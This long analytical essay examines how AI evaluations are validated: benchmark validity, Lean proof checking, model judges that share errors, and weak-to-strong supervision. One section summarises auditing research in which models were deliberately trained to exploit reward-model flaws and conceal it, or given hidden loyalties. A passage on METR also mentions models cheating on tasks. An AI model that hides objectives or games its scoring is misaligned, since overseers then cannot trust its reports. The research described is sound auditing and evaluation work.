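*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a model's outputs and then writes automatic checks for each one. Meanwhile, the user marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks. Nine people who worked with AI models in industry tried it. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading helped them work out their criteria. They added criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of mistake and reinterpreted the ones they had. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. Some criteria seemed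 to depend on which outputs a person had happened to see, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix the standard before looking at what the model produces.

*Steering Semantic Data Processing with DocWrangler* (Shankar et al., 2025) describes a similar circle. People who use AI models to analyse large collections of documents have to understand the documents to write good instructions, but they have to run some instructions before they can understand the documents. OpenAI's auditors also changed their categories as they worked. In February they had sorted most faulty tests into two groups, tests that were too strict and tests that covered too much. By July they had four categories, including tests that were too lenient and instructions that were misleading.

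The sample was only nine people, and their tool asked for criteria and grades together, which may have encouraged them to revise. But the experience will be familiar to people who have marked many essays.

A particularist can welcome half of the finding, that graders revised their criteria because of outputs they could see were bad. Chisholm revised his principle about perception in the same way, because of a woman who seemed to see a sheep. A grader who notices an unexpected kind of mistake and writes a new criterion to cover it has judged the case before she has the criterion. To the other half, that people needed criteria to grade, the particularist can reply that they needed them only to record their assessments, since we can see that a summary has missed the point of a court judgment before we have a criterion for that mistake.

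The reinterpreted criteria are harder to explain in this way. Suppose someone is checking whether a model has listed the people and companies mentioned in some short messages. At first she marks an answer wrong if it lists a hashtag. After forty messages, she notices that many of the hashtags are company names and starts to accept them. Her criterion has changed, and so has her verdict on answers she has already marked. This looks more like the joint revision of cases and criteria than like particularism, because she didn't derive the criterion from fixed verdicts.

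Changing the criterion partway through marking can also distort the score. If the evaluator marked 50 of 200 answers under the old criterion and would now change a fifth of those marks, 10 marks are out of date. If they all err in the same direction, the score is wrong by 5 percentage points, which may be more than the difference between two competing systems. She can mark everything again once her criteria stop changing, or have someone else mark the same answers in a different order.

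Particularists can also distinguish between clear and unclear cases. Wright found order effects only in unclear cases, and graders may likewise be inconsistent only in those. A tester could then build the key from answers that nobody would mark differently on another day, such as a summary that names the wrong party as the winner of a lawsuit. This would make the key much more reliable, but it would leave out most of the differences between a good summary and a merely adequate one, which are what people want to know about once a system has stopped making obvious mistakes.

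## Evaluating an AI system by a separately validated method

A grader who changes her standard while marking may unintentionally favour the system she expects to do well. To prevent this, testers can settle on the test first, look for reasons to trust it that don't depend on liking its results, and then accept the results even when they are surprising. This is the closest that AI evaluation comes to methodism, though the comparison is again an interpretation.

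### Accepting a surprising result

Suppose a company has tried two AI models for a week and is 80% sure that model A does its work better than model B. It then runs a test, and B wins. If the test ranks pairs of models correctly 95% of the time, the company should now be only about 17% sure that A is better. If the test is right only 60% of the time, the company should still be about 73% sure. The company has no reason to run the test if it will believe the result only when A wins.

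The result for A and B doesn't show how reliable the test is. The company needs other evidence for that, and if it has some, its choice of test isn't arbitrary in the way Chisholm thought Locke's choice of criterion was. A good test can also let people judge a system's work on questions that nobody has answered.

Psychologists have worked for decades on what evidence justifies a test, because they measure qualities such as personality that nobody can observe directly. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote one of the founding papers on the subject in 1955.

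### Olympiad problems as a test of reasoning

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its model had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. That score would have won a student a gold medal.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares two claims that someone might base on such a result. The first is that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and the second is that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The second claim goes much further beyond the score. The paper therefore treats validity as a property of claims as well as tests, and quotes Cronbach and Meehl's remark that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

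Anyone can check the claim about linear algebra by setting the questions and counting the right answers. Salaudeen and colleagues call an observable result of this kind a criterion, which is the psychologists' use of the word and has nothing to do with Chisholm's. Reasoning is what they call a construct, an abstract quality that we can measure only indirectly. They distinguish five main kinds of validity:

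| Kind of validity | What it asks about olympiad problems |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the problems cover everything that matters to reasoning? |
| Criterion | Do the scores predict or match some other result that we can observe? |
| Construct | Do the scores reflect reasoning and nothing else? |
| External | Would the system do as well in other settings and formats? |
| Consequential | What happens when people rely on the scores? |

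Content validity is doubtful here because reasoning includes common sense and noticing errors in one's own thinking, and olympiad problems test little of either.

To establish criterion validity, we could give the same fifty models both the olympiad problems and the textbook questions. If models that do well on one also do well on the other, we can use the olympiad to predict textbook scores, even if nobody agrees about what mathematical reasoning is. Showing that the olympiad predicts success in research would be much harder. *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad*, published by todayheadline, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a professor at Imperial College London, who arrived at Cambridge with an olympiad gold medal and was "in no position to help" the research mathematicians there.

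Construct validity has several parts. Olympiad scores should agree with other tests of reasoning (convergent validity) and shouldn't agree too closely with tests of other things, such as memory for published problems (discriminant validity). If reasoning has distinct sub-skills, the scores should reflect them (structural validity).

External validity depends on how the companies ran the test. Models often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest. A model that solves a problem in half its attempts would solve it about 94% of the time if it had four attempts and could always pick out a correct one. Each student had one attempt. Gregor Dolinar, the president of the olympiad, said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people had helped.

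Consequential validity would suffer if developers concentrated on olympiad problems and neglected other kinds of reasoning.

A tester who claims only that the system can solve olympiad problems doesn't need most of this evidence. She has measured that ability directly, so she needs to show only that the problems are representative and that the result would hold outside the test. In a Scientific American interview, two members of OpenAI's olympiad team discussed how a system that writes complex proofs could help lead to artificial general intelligence. An olympiad medal gives very little support to such a broad claim.

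### What the makers of benchmarks offer

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often the makers of benchmarks provide such evidence. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, of which 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, screened these and left 522. A team of 29 experts then chose 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark and answered 21 questions about each. They found that:

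- 78.2% of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 27.0% took at least some of their questions from whatever source was easiest to get hold of.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

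The lack of statistics matters because small gaps in scores can easily be due to chance. Suppose two models score 80% and 76% on separate sets of 200 questions. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between two equally good models, so this result gives little reason to prefer the first.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the quality they want to measure, measure nothing else, choose representative tasks, admit the limits of any data they reuse, prepare for models that have already seen the questions, use statistics, analyse the models' errors, and justify their claim about what the benchmark measures. Most of this work can happen before anybody tests a model, as a methodist would want, but analysing errors requires reading particular wrong answers to see whether the models failed because they lack the quality being measured.

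They apply the recommendations to GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid for that subject. They are more cautious about using it as a test of logical reasoning. They also note that models do much worse on newly written problems of the same sort, which suggests that the models had seen some of the originals.

The review has its own weaknesses. A second reviewer went through 46 of the papers, and agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. The team validated its own method of screening papers with GPT-4o mini by comparing the model's decisions with people's on 50 papers.

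### Saying what a capacity should go with

If nobody agrees about what reasoning is, it is hard to show that any test measures it. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2026) addresses this problem by arguing for nomological networks, an idea that Cronbach and Meehl proposed. A nomological network is a set of expected relations between a capacity, other capacities and the tasks that we use to measure them. What we mean by "reasoning" depends on its place in the network.

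He prefers this to two later accounts of validity. Denny Borsboom requires that the capacity exist and cause the scores, which is hard to establish for a language model. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence supports each use of the scores, but their approach gives researchers little help in defining reasoning.

Freiesleben describes four steps:

1. Write down which tasks make up the capacity and how it should relate to others. He starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed for human abilities. Reasoning then includes tasks such as continuing a sequence and solving syllogisms. It should go with working memory, and he also expects it to be independent of emotional intelligence.
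2. Design a benchmark for each task and check that it is valid.
3. Combine the task scores into a score for the capacity, and see whether the scores of many models show the expected relations.
4. If they don't, revise the benchmarks or the network and try again.

On this approach, olympiad problems would be only one of many measures of reasoning. The order is methodist, because the theory comes before the test. The last step is closer to joint revision, since a mismatch may come from an error in either the benchmarks or the theory. For example, some studies suggest that language models can reason very well and still have poor working memory. Either a test is bad or models reason differently from people. Freiesleben thinks we should usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their designers are still learning how to validate them. This seems sensible at present, although it partly shields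 a theory of human minds from evidence that it doesn't fit machines.

It also matters why two tests agree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and asked whether benchmarks for the same quality ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks for the same aspect of safety often agreed only weakly. Knowledge benchmarks and reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other about as well as they agreed among themselves, so the two kinds may not measure different things. How a benchmark asked for and scored answers, such as multiple choice or free text marked by a model judge, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as the quality it was supposed to measure.

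Desai and colleagues also looked at BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

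Weak agreement doesn't prove that the safety benchmarks are bad, since bias may be several qualities that needn't occur together. Strong agreement may also come from a general ability that helps with nearly every test, which the analysis didn't control for. Desai and colleagues point out a more basic difficulty, a new instance of the problem of the criterion. Few if any benchmarks have good evidence of validity, so researchers can check a new one only against others that may be invalid. Desai and colleagues compare each benchmark with a group, which protects against one bad benchmark but not against a fault that most of the group share.

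### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a method that doesn't need this kind of support. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people and AI systems can write mathematical statements and proofs for a computer to check. Much of Lean helps authors fill in routine steps to produce a completely explicit proof. A fairly small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results.

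For example, a number is even if it equals some number added to itself. To prove that the sum of two even numbers, a + a and b + b, is even, we have to name a number that gives this sum when added to itself. We name a + b. The kernel then checks the steps that turn (a + a) + (b + b) into (a + b) + (a + b). If we named a × b instead, no valid steps would lead to (a × b) + (a × b), and the kernel would reject the proof.

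The kernel's verdict is the same whether a professor or a program that guesses at random suggested a + b. Nobody needs to know how reliable the source is, so the circularity that troubled the auditors of answer keys doesn't arise.

Formal proof checking is the best example of the methodist strategy. Mathematicians can examine the rules before they see a particular proof, other programmers can write independent checkers, and every theorem has to meet the same standard, however surprising it is. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by one of its models, each with a formal proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model generated the arguments, while OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and take responsibility for their correctness.

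### What the kernel leaves to people

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement is what they meant. In Lean, subtraction between natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Somebody who forgets this could prove that a − b is never negative when a and b are natural numbers. The kernel would accept the proof, even though the claim is false in ordinary arithmetic. A theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its conditions, as with a theorem about even primes greater than 2.

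An author can also add an axiom that assumes what is to be proved, or leave a marked gap in the proof. Lean can list the axioms and gaps that a proof relies on, so anyone who checks can easily find them. A wrong definition is harder to catch, because only a person who understands the subject will notice the error.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model tried roughly 4,000 problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalisation.

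OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A kernel would reject a faithful translation of an argument containing that error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. A kernel can catch a faulty proof, but not an unintended hypothesis or a wrong citation.

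Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He worries about the ones without Lean proofs, some of which probably contain errors that may be serious.

An earlier result shows that a Lean proof can be sound and still not support the paper that comes with it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, with a written proof and a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper. OpenAI said that its models might have found two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean kernel has checked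 only one, and people who want to rely on the other have to check it themselves.

The kernel also certifies proofs rather than the system that wrote them. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, and outsiders can't judge how good the model is without them. If each family settled one of the 4,000 problems, the success rate would be about 9%, but that rate means little unless we know how hard the problems were and who chose them. Some proofs may be correct but of little use. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, called some of the texts "AI garbage", and Melissa Lee, of Monash University, wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Inferring mathematical ability from the 722 manuscripts requires the same kinds of evidence as inferring it from the olympiad medal.

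### One system, several scores

Most evaluations have nothing like a kernel, and the choice of method can change the result enormously. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting these attempts as failures lowers the estimate, while counting them as successes raises it. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

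Cheating should count as failure if the aim is to find out whether the model can be trusted with long jobs, though at least some of it might reasonably count as success if the worry is what the model could achieve by any means. Fixing the rule in advance would prevent testers from choosing the figure they like best, but someone would still have to judge whether a particular attempt was cheating or a clever solution that the task's designers hadn't thought of.

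The ARC Prize Foundation reported a similar gap in September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle environments that people can solve completely. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score to compare the model with others, because every company's model runs on the same standard harness. The higher score better indicates what the model can do with tools designed for it.

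Both harnesses could pass every validity check, each for a different claim. Validation can therefore show that a score supports a claim, but the tester has to decide which claim to make. This is a problem for methodists only if they expected the method to determine the claim.

### What certifies the certifier

A sceptic can ask why we trust the source of any evidence for a test, and then why we trust whatever supports that source. For benchmarks, this chain of support often leads to other benchmarks, whereas for the proof checker Lean it ends at the rules, the axioms and the program that applies them.

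Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so a proof that the kernel's rules are consistent has to use assumptions from outside them. Mathematicians trust the rules partly because they find them obvious and partly because decades of use have turned up no contradiction. If the kernel accepted a proof that 1 = 0, they would conclude that the program or the rules had a fault rather than doubt that 1 and 0 are different. Users of Coq, an older proof assistant, have found faults in its checker by getting it to accept a contradiction.

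So we would reject even the best method if it conflicted with a few simple cases. This concedes only a little to particularism, because no mathematician doubts those cases, and the kernel can then settle millions of steps that no one could check with the same confidence.

### Models with planted flaws

Testers who look for hidden faults in AI models don't have a kernel, and they usually don't know which models have a fault to find. Some researchers have therefore made their own cases. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested audits on a model that they had deliberately spoiled:

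1. They trained a model on invented documents about the mistakes of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such mistake was to prefer recipes that include chocolate.
2. They trained the model to exploit some of these mistakes, and to hide that it was doing so.
3. They checked that it also exploited mistakes that the training had never rewarded, which suggested a general aim of pleasing reward models.
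4. They asked four teams, who didn't know what the flaw was, to investigate.

Three teams found the hidden aim using several techniques, including searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its replies, did not find it.

Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different tools, and some tools that did well in separate trials didn't help it. The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on invented documents were easier to catch than models trained on examples of the behaviour.

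Planting flaws looks like a return to particularism, because the auditors trust a technique only if it gets known cases right. If a technique missed every planted flaw, they would give up the technique and still believe the flaws were there. But unlike Moore's knowledge of his hand, their knowledge of the flaws comes from training the model to have them, keeping records, and measuring its behaviour afterwards, so a methodist can say that one set of methods has validated another. A particularist will answer that someone had to read those records and results correctly. The audits don't settle this dispute, but they show that both sides can agree on how to find out which techniques work.

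An auditor who called every model flawed would find every planted flaw, so a fair trial also has to include sound models. Passing such a trial doesn't by itself show that a technique will find flaws nobody planted. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nine out of ten planted ones. If it finds nothing in a new model, the chance that the model has a flaw falls from 10% to about 1%. But if accidental flaws are harder to detect and the audit finds only half of them, the chance is still about 5%.

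## What agreement proves when the judge and the judged share errors

Particularists and methodists both compare cases with criteria, and treat agreement between them as a reason to trust one or the other. It is a reason only if the two would probably have disagreed had that one been wrong. Wittgenstein imagined someone buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true. The copies would agree even if the reports were false, so their agreement gives the buyer no reason to believe the reports.

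### Roxanne's fuel gauge

*Roxanne Gas Gauge* (2024) retells Jonathan Vogel's example of a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge reads and has never checked it independently. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full. She can also see what the gauge reads, so she notes that it read "full", that the tank was full, and that the gauge was therefore right. After months she concludes that the gauge is reliable, since it has been right every time. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

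Vogel used the example against reliabilism. If the gauge works well, reliabilists have to say that Roxanne knew how full the tank was each time. She also knew what the gauge read, because she saw it. So she has generalised in the ordinary way from things she knows, yet she obviously hasn't tested the gauge.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that there is similar trouble for anyone who thinks a source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable. This includes particularists such as Lemos and Sankey, who hold that we can know there is a table in front of us without first vindicating our eyesight. One of Cohen's examples goes:

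1. The table looks red.
2. The table is red.
3. If the table is red, it is not white with red lights shining on it.
4. So the table is not white with red lights shining on it.

If looking at the table is enough for us to know claim 2, we seem able to rule out trick lighting without examining the lights. Cohen called this easy knowledge. Moore's proof of an external world faces the same objection. Particularists can't avoid the objection by requiring us to know first that our eyes are reliable, because that is what the sceptic demands.

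According to *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, the complaint is that we would deserve criticism if we tried to find out about the lights in this way, even though 4 validly follows from 2 and 3.

Some arithmetic supports the complaint. Suppose that, of 100 rooms like this one, 9 have a red table in ordinary light, 1 has a white table under red lights, and 90 have a table that doesn't look red. Before we look, we should be 99% sure that we aren't in the room with the trick lights. Once the table looks red, we must be in one of the other ten rooms, so we should be only 90% sure. Seeing a red-looking table makes it much more likely that the table is red, but it also makes trick lighting more likely. So if we are entitled to dismiss the possibility of trick lighting, it must be for some reason other than how the table looks.

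A particularist can reply that we were already entitled to discount trick lighting, under St Augustine's principle of trusting the senses. But then our general reason to trust our eyes didn't come from any particular case, which moves the particularist some way towards methodism. Cohen later suggested how we might get such a reason. We suppose that a table looks red, infer within the supposition that it is red, and conclude, before looking at anything, that tables which look red are generally red. Critics object that we can infer how something is from how it looks only when it does look that way to us, not when we merely suppose that it does.

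In *Easy knowledge*, Peter Markie defends the idea that a source can give us knowledge before we have vetted it, and questions whether the bootstrapping case is possible as Cohen presents it. If it is possible, particularists can still say that Roxanne knew every day how much fuel she had, but that her record isn't evidence that the gauge is reliable, because she would have compiled the same record with a broken gauge. They then have to admit that we can know every item in a sample and still be unable to generalise from it, but we already accept this in other cases. A fisherman whose net lets through everything shorter than ten centimetres may know the length of each fish he has caught, but he can't conclude that the lake has no smaller ones.

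### What twenty matches are worth

We can measure how much a check tells us by asking how probable its result would be if each of the rival hypotheses were true. Suppose a method is right either 90% or 60% of the time, and we compare its verdicts on 20 questions with a correct key that somebody compiled without using the method. It gets 18 right. This result is more probable for the 90% method than for the 60% method by a factor of

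(0.9/0.6)^18 × (0.1/0.4)^2 ≈ 92

If we initially thought the two hypotheses were equally likely, we should now be about 99% sure that the method is 90% accurate.

Now suppose the key consists of the method's own verdicts. The method scores 20 out of 20 whichever hypothesis is true, so the factor is 1 and we are as undecided as before. Roxanne's months of records are a check of this kind.

Most checks fall somewhere between these extremes. The table assumes that the key repeats some proportion of the method's mistakes and is right about everything else. The scores are those expected of a 90% accurate method, rounded to the nearest whole question.

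| Share of the method's mistakes that the key repeats | Agreement if the method is 90% accurate | Agreement if it is 60% accurate | Score | Odds in favour of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 18 of 20 | 92 to 1 |
| Half | 95% | 80% | 19 of 20 | 6.5 to 1 |
| Nine tenths | 99% | 96% | 20 of 20 | 1.9 to 1 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 1 to 1 |

If we know how many mistakes the key shares with the method, we can compensate by asking more questions. If the key shares half the mistakes, we need about 48 questions to learn as much as we would from 20 with an independent key. If it shares nine tenths, we need about 270.

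When a method may share errors with the answer key, their agreement usually doesn't show how accurate the method is. If a method agrees with the key 95% of the time, it may be 90% accurate and share half its mistakes with the key, or 60% accurate and share seven eighths of them. The expected agreement is the same in both cases, so asking more questions won't tell them apart. For that we need evidence about where the key came from or what kinds of mistake it contains.

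### Checking a model judge against people

Testers usually validate a model judge by having people and the judge grade the same sample of answers, then comparing the grades. The raw rate of agreement can be misleading. If the people and the judge each pass about 85% of the answers, they would agree about 75% of the time even if the judge chose which answers to pass at random.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen (not the philosopher) proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

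κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. If the judge and the people agree on 85% of the answers, and chance alone would give 75%, then kappa is 0.10/0.25, or 0.4. The 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because if the people passed 85% of the answers, a judge that passed every answer would agree with them just as often and have a kappa of 0.

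Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, note that model judges tend to favour long answers and answers in certain positions, and that human graders sometimes do too. If both prefer the longer of two equally good summaries, they will agree more often than chance predicts, and kappa will rise. One way to look for this is to pad some answers without adding content and see whether the grades change.

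### A judge from another company

Researchers have found that models favour their own answers, so testers often use a judge from a different company. This helps only if the two companies' models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. On Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions), each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On average, they agreed 60% of the time. On HuggingFace's leaderboard (349 models, 12,032 questions), most questions have ten options. Random choice would produce agreement 12.7% of the time, and the models averaged 42.3%.

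Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which had no publicly stated connection, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer it had also given. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected their right answers to questions it had got wrong. Some judges especially overrated models from their own company.

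Some of the agreement among accurate models may come from mistakes in the leaderboards' answer keys, which Kim and colleagues treated as correct. Suppose that 5% of a key is wrong, that each question has four options, and that two models are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. When the key marks both models wrong, usually the key is wrong and both models are right. The models would give the same answer on about 78% of the questions where both are marked wrong. For two models that are right 60% of the time, the figure would be about 37%, close to the one in three expected by chance. So a faulty key could make models' errors look more alike as the models improve. It would not easily explain why models from one company share more errors than equally accurate models from different companies.

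To study judges that mark free-text answers, Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions in 14 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers and the answer key to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the key.

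Their measure of similarity, CAPA, has the same form as kappa, but its chance term is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Two such models, each right 90% of the time, will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. A high CAPA between a judge and the model it marks is a warning, unlike a high kappa against trusted human labels, which is a good sign.

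One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which comes from another company. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Across all nine judges, models scored higher the more similar they were to the judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

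Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even across developers. This is worrying for anyone who plans to rely more on model judges as models get better. They point out that they have shown only a correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it receives. To show that similarity causes the high marks, somebody would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

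Both studies used models that are now old. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro provides more recent but less direct evidence. In it, AI agents flagged lenient tests less than half as often as human engineers did. The agents may have overlooked the same gaps in a program as the models that wrote it, or they may just have classified the faults differently.

### Claude's share of the work, as Claude rates it

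Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied on a closely related judge in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways for the public to follow AI development, including an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI and draws on internal records such as Slack messages. The scale runs from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

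By Anthropic's count, Claude led under 1% of the company's AI R&D work in February and 26% in August, when more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work.

A small bias at the boundary between AL3 and AL4 would greatly change the estimate of how much work Claude led. Suppose 90% of the work in August was at one of these two levels. If the rater wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, Claude would really have led about 19% of the work, not the reported 26%. If it wrongly rated one in four, the true figure would be about 5%.

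The February figure makes the larger bias less plausible. If 40% of the work had been at AL3 in February, a rater that promoted a quarter of it would have reported at least 10%, but the index showed under 1%. So a constant bias can't explain much of the rise unless there was very little AL3 work then. But the bias may have changed, for example if Anthropic changed the rating model or if Claude began writing more of the records that the rater reads.

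People who know the projects could check the ratings by rating a random sample without seeing the model's verdicts, and Anthropic could publish the kappa. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic thinks other labs could reproduce the index and third parties could validate it.

In November 2026 METR published an outside assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to AI. This fits the direction of the index, but METR estimated speed, and development could go twice as fast whether Claude led 10% of the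 work or 26%.

METR is less likely than a Claude model to make Claude's mistakes. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it disagreed with the company about its early-warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it. METR's agreement on other points is stronger evidence because it was evidently willing to disagree.

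But outsiders can't easily check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepting that the redactions make checking harder. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

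### Testing supervision while a better judge exists

At Anthropic, people who know the projects could in principle rate the work themselves. But for some answers, nobody available can tell whether they are right, so a tester has no human labels to validate a judge. Researchers have proposed practising on questions with a trusted answer key. They hide the key from the supervisor, have the supervisor check or train a system that is better than the supervisor at the task in at least some respects, and then use the key to see how well the supervision worked.

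Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in 2022. People without specialist knowledge used an unreliable AI model to help them answer difficult exam questions and questions about long texts they had little time to read. They did better than the model alone and better than people without help. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a weak model to supervise a stronger one, training it on the weak model's answers, mistakes included. The stronger model often became more accurate than its supervisor, which they called weak-to-strong generalization.

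Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The average accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before this training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor, already trained on the task | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's answers | 82.5% |
| Student trained on the correct answers | 86.3% |

The weak supervision closed a little under half of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct answers. Where the supervisor was wrong but a student trained on correct answers was right, the weakly supervised student was right 71.9% of the time, so it hadn't simply copied the supervisor. It also gained more on tasks where its answers had initially differed more from the supervisor's, as we would expect if a check is more useful when the two make different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was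 −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

Audits of models with planted flaws use much the same method, and the AuditBench results suggest that success in one kind of case may not carry over to another.

To apply these results to questions that have no better judge, we have to assume that the supervisor will miss the system's mistakes no more often there than it did in the tests. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the supervisor catches 80% of the wrong answers, as it did in the tests, and never rejects a right one. It rejects 80 answers, and about 2% of those it accepts are wrong. If it catches only 30% of the wrong answers on harder questions, it rejects 30, and about 7% of those it accepts are wrong. Anyone who looked only at the number of rejections would think the system had improved.

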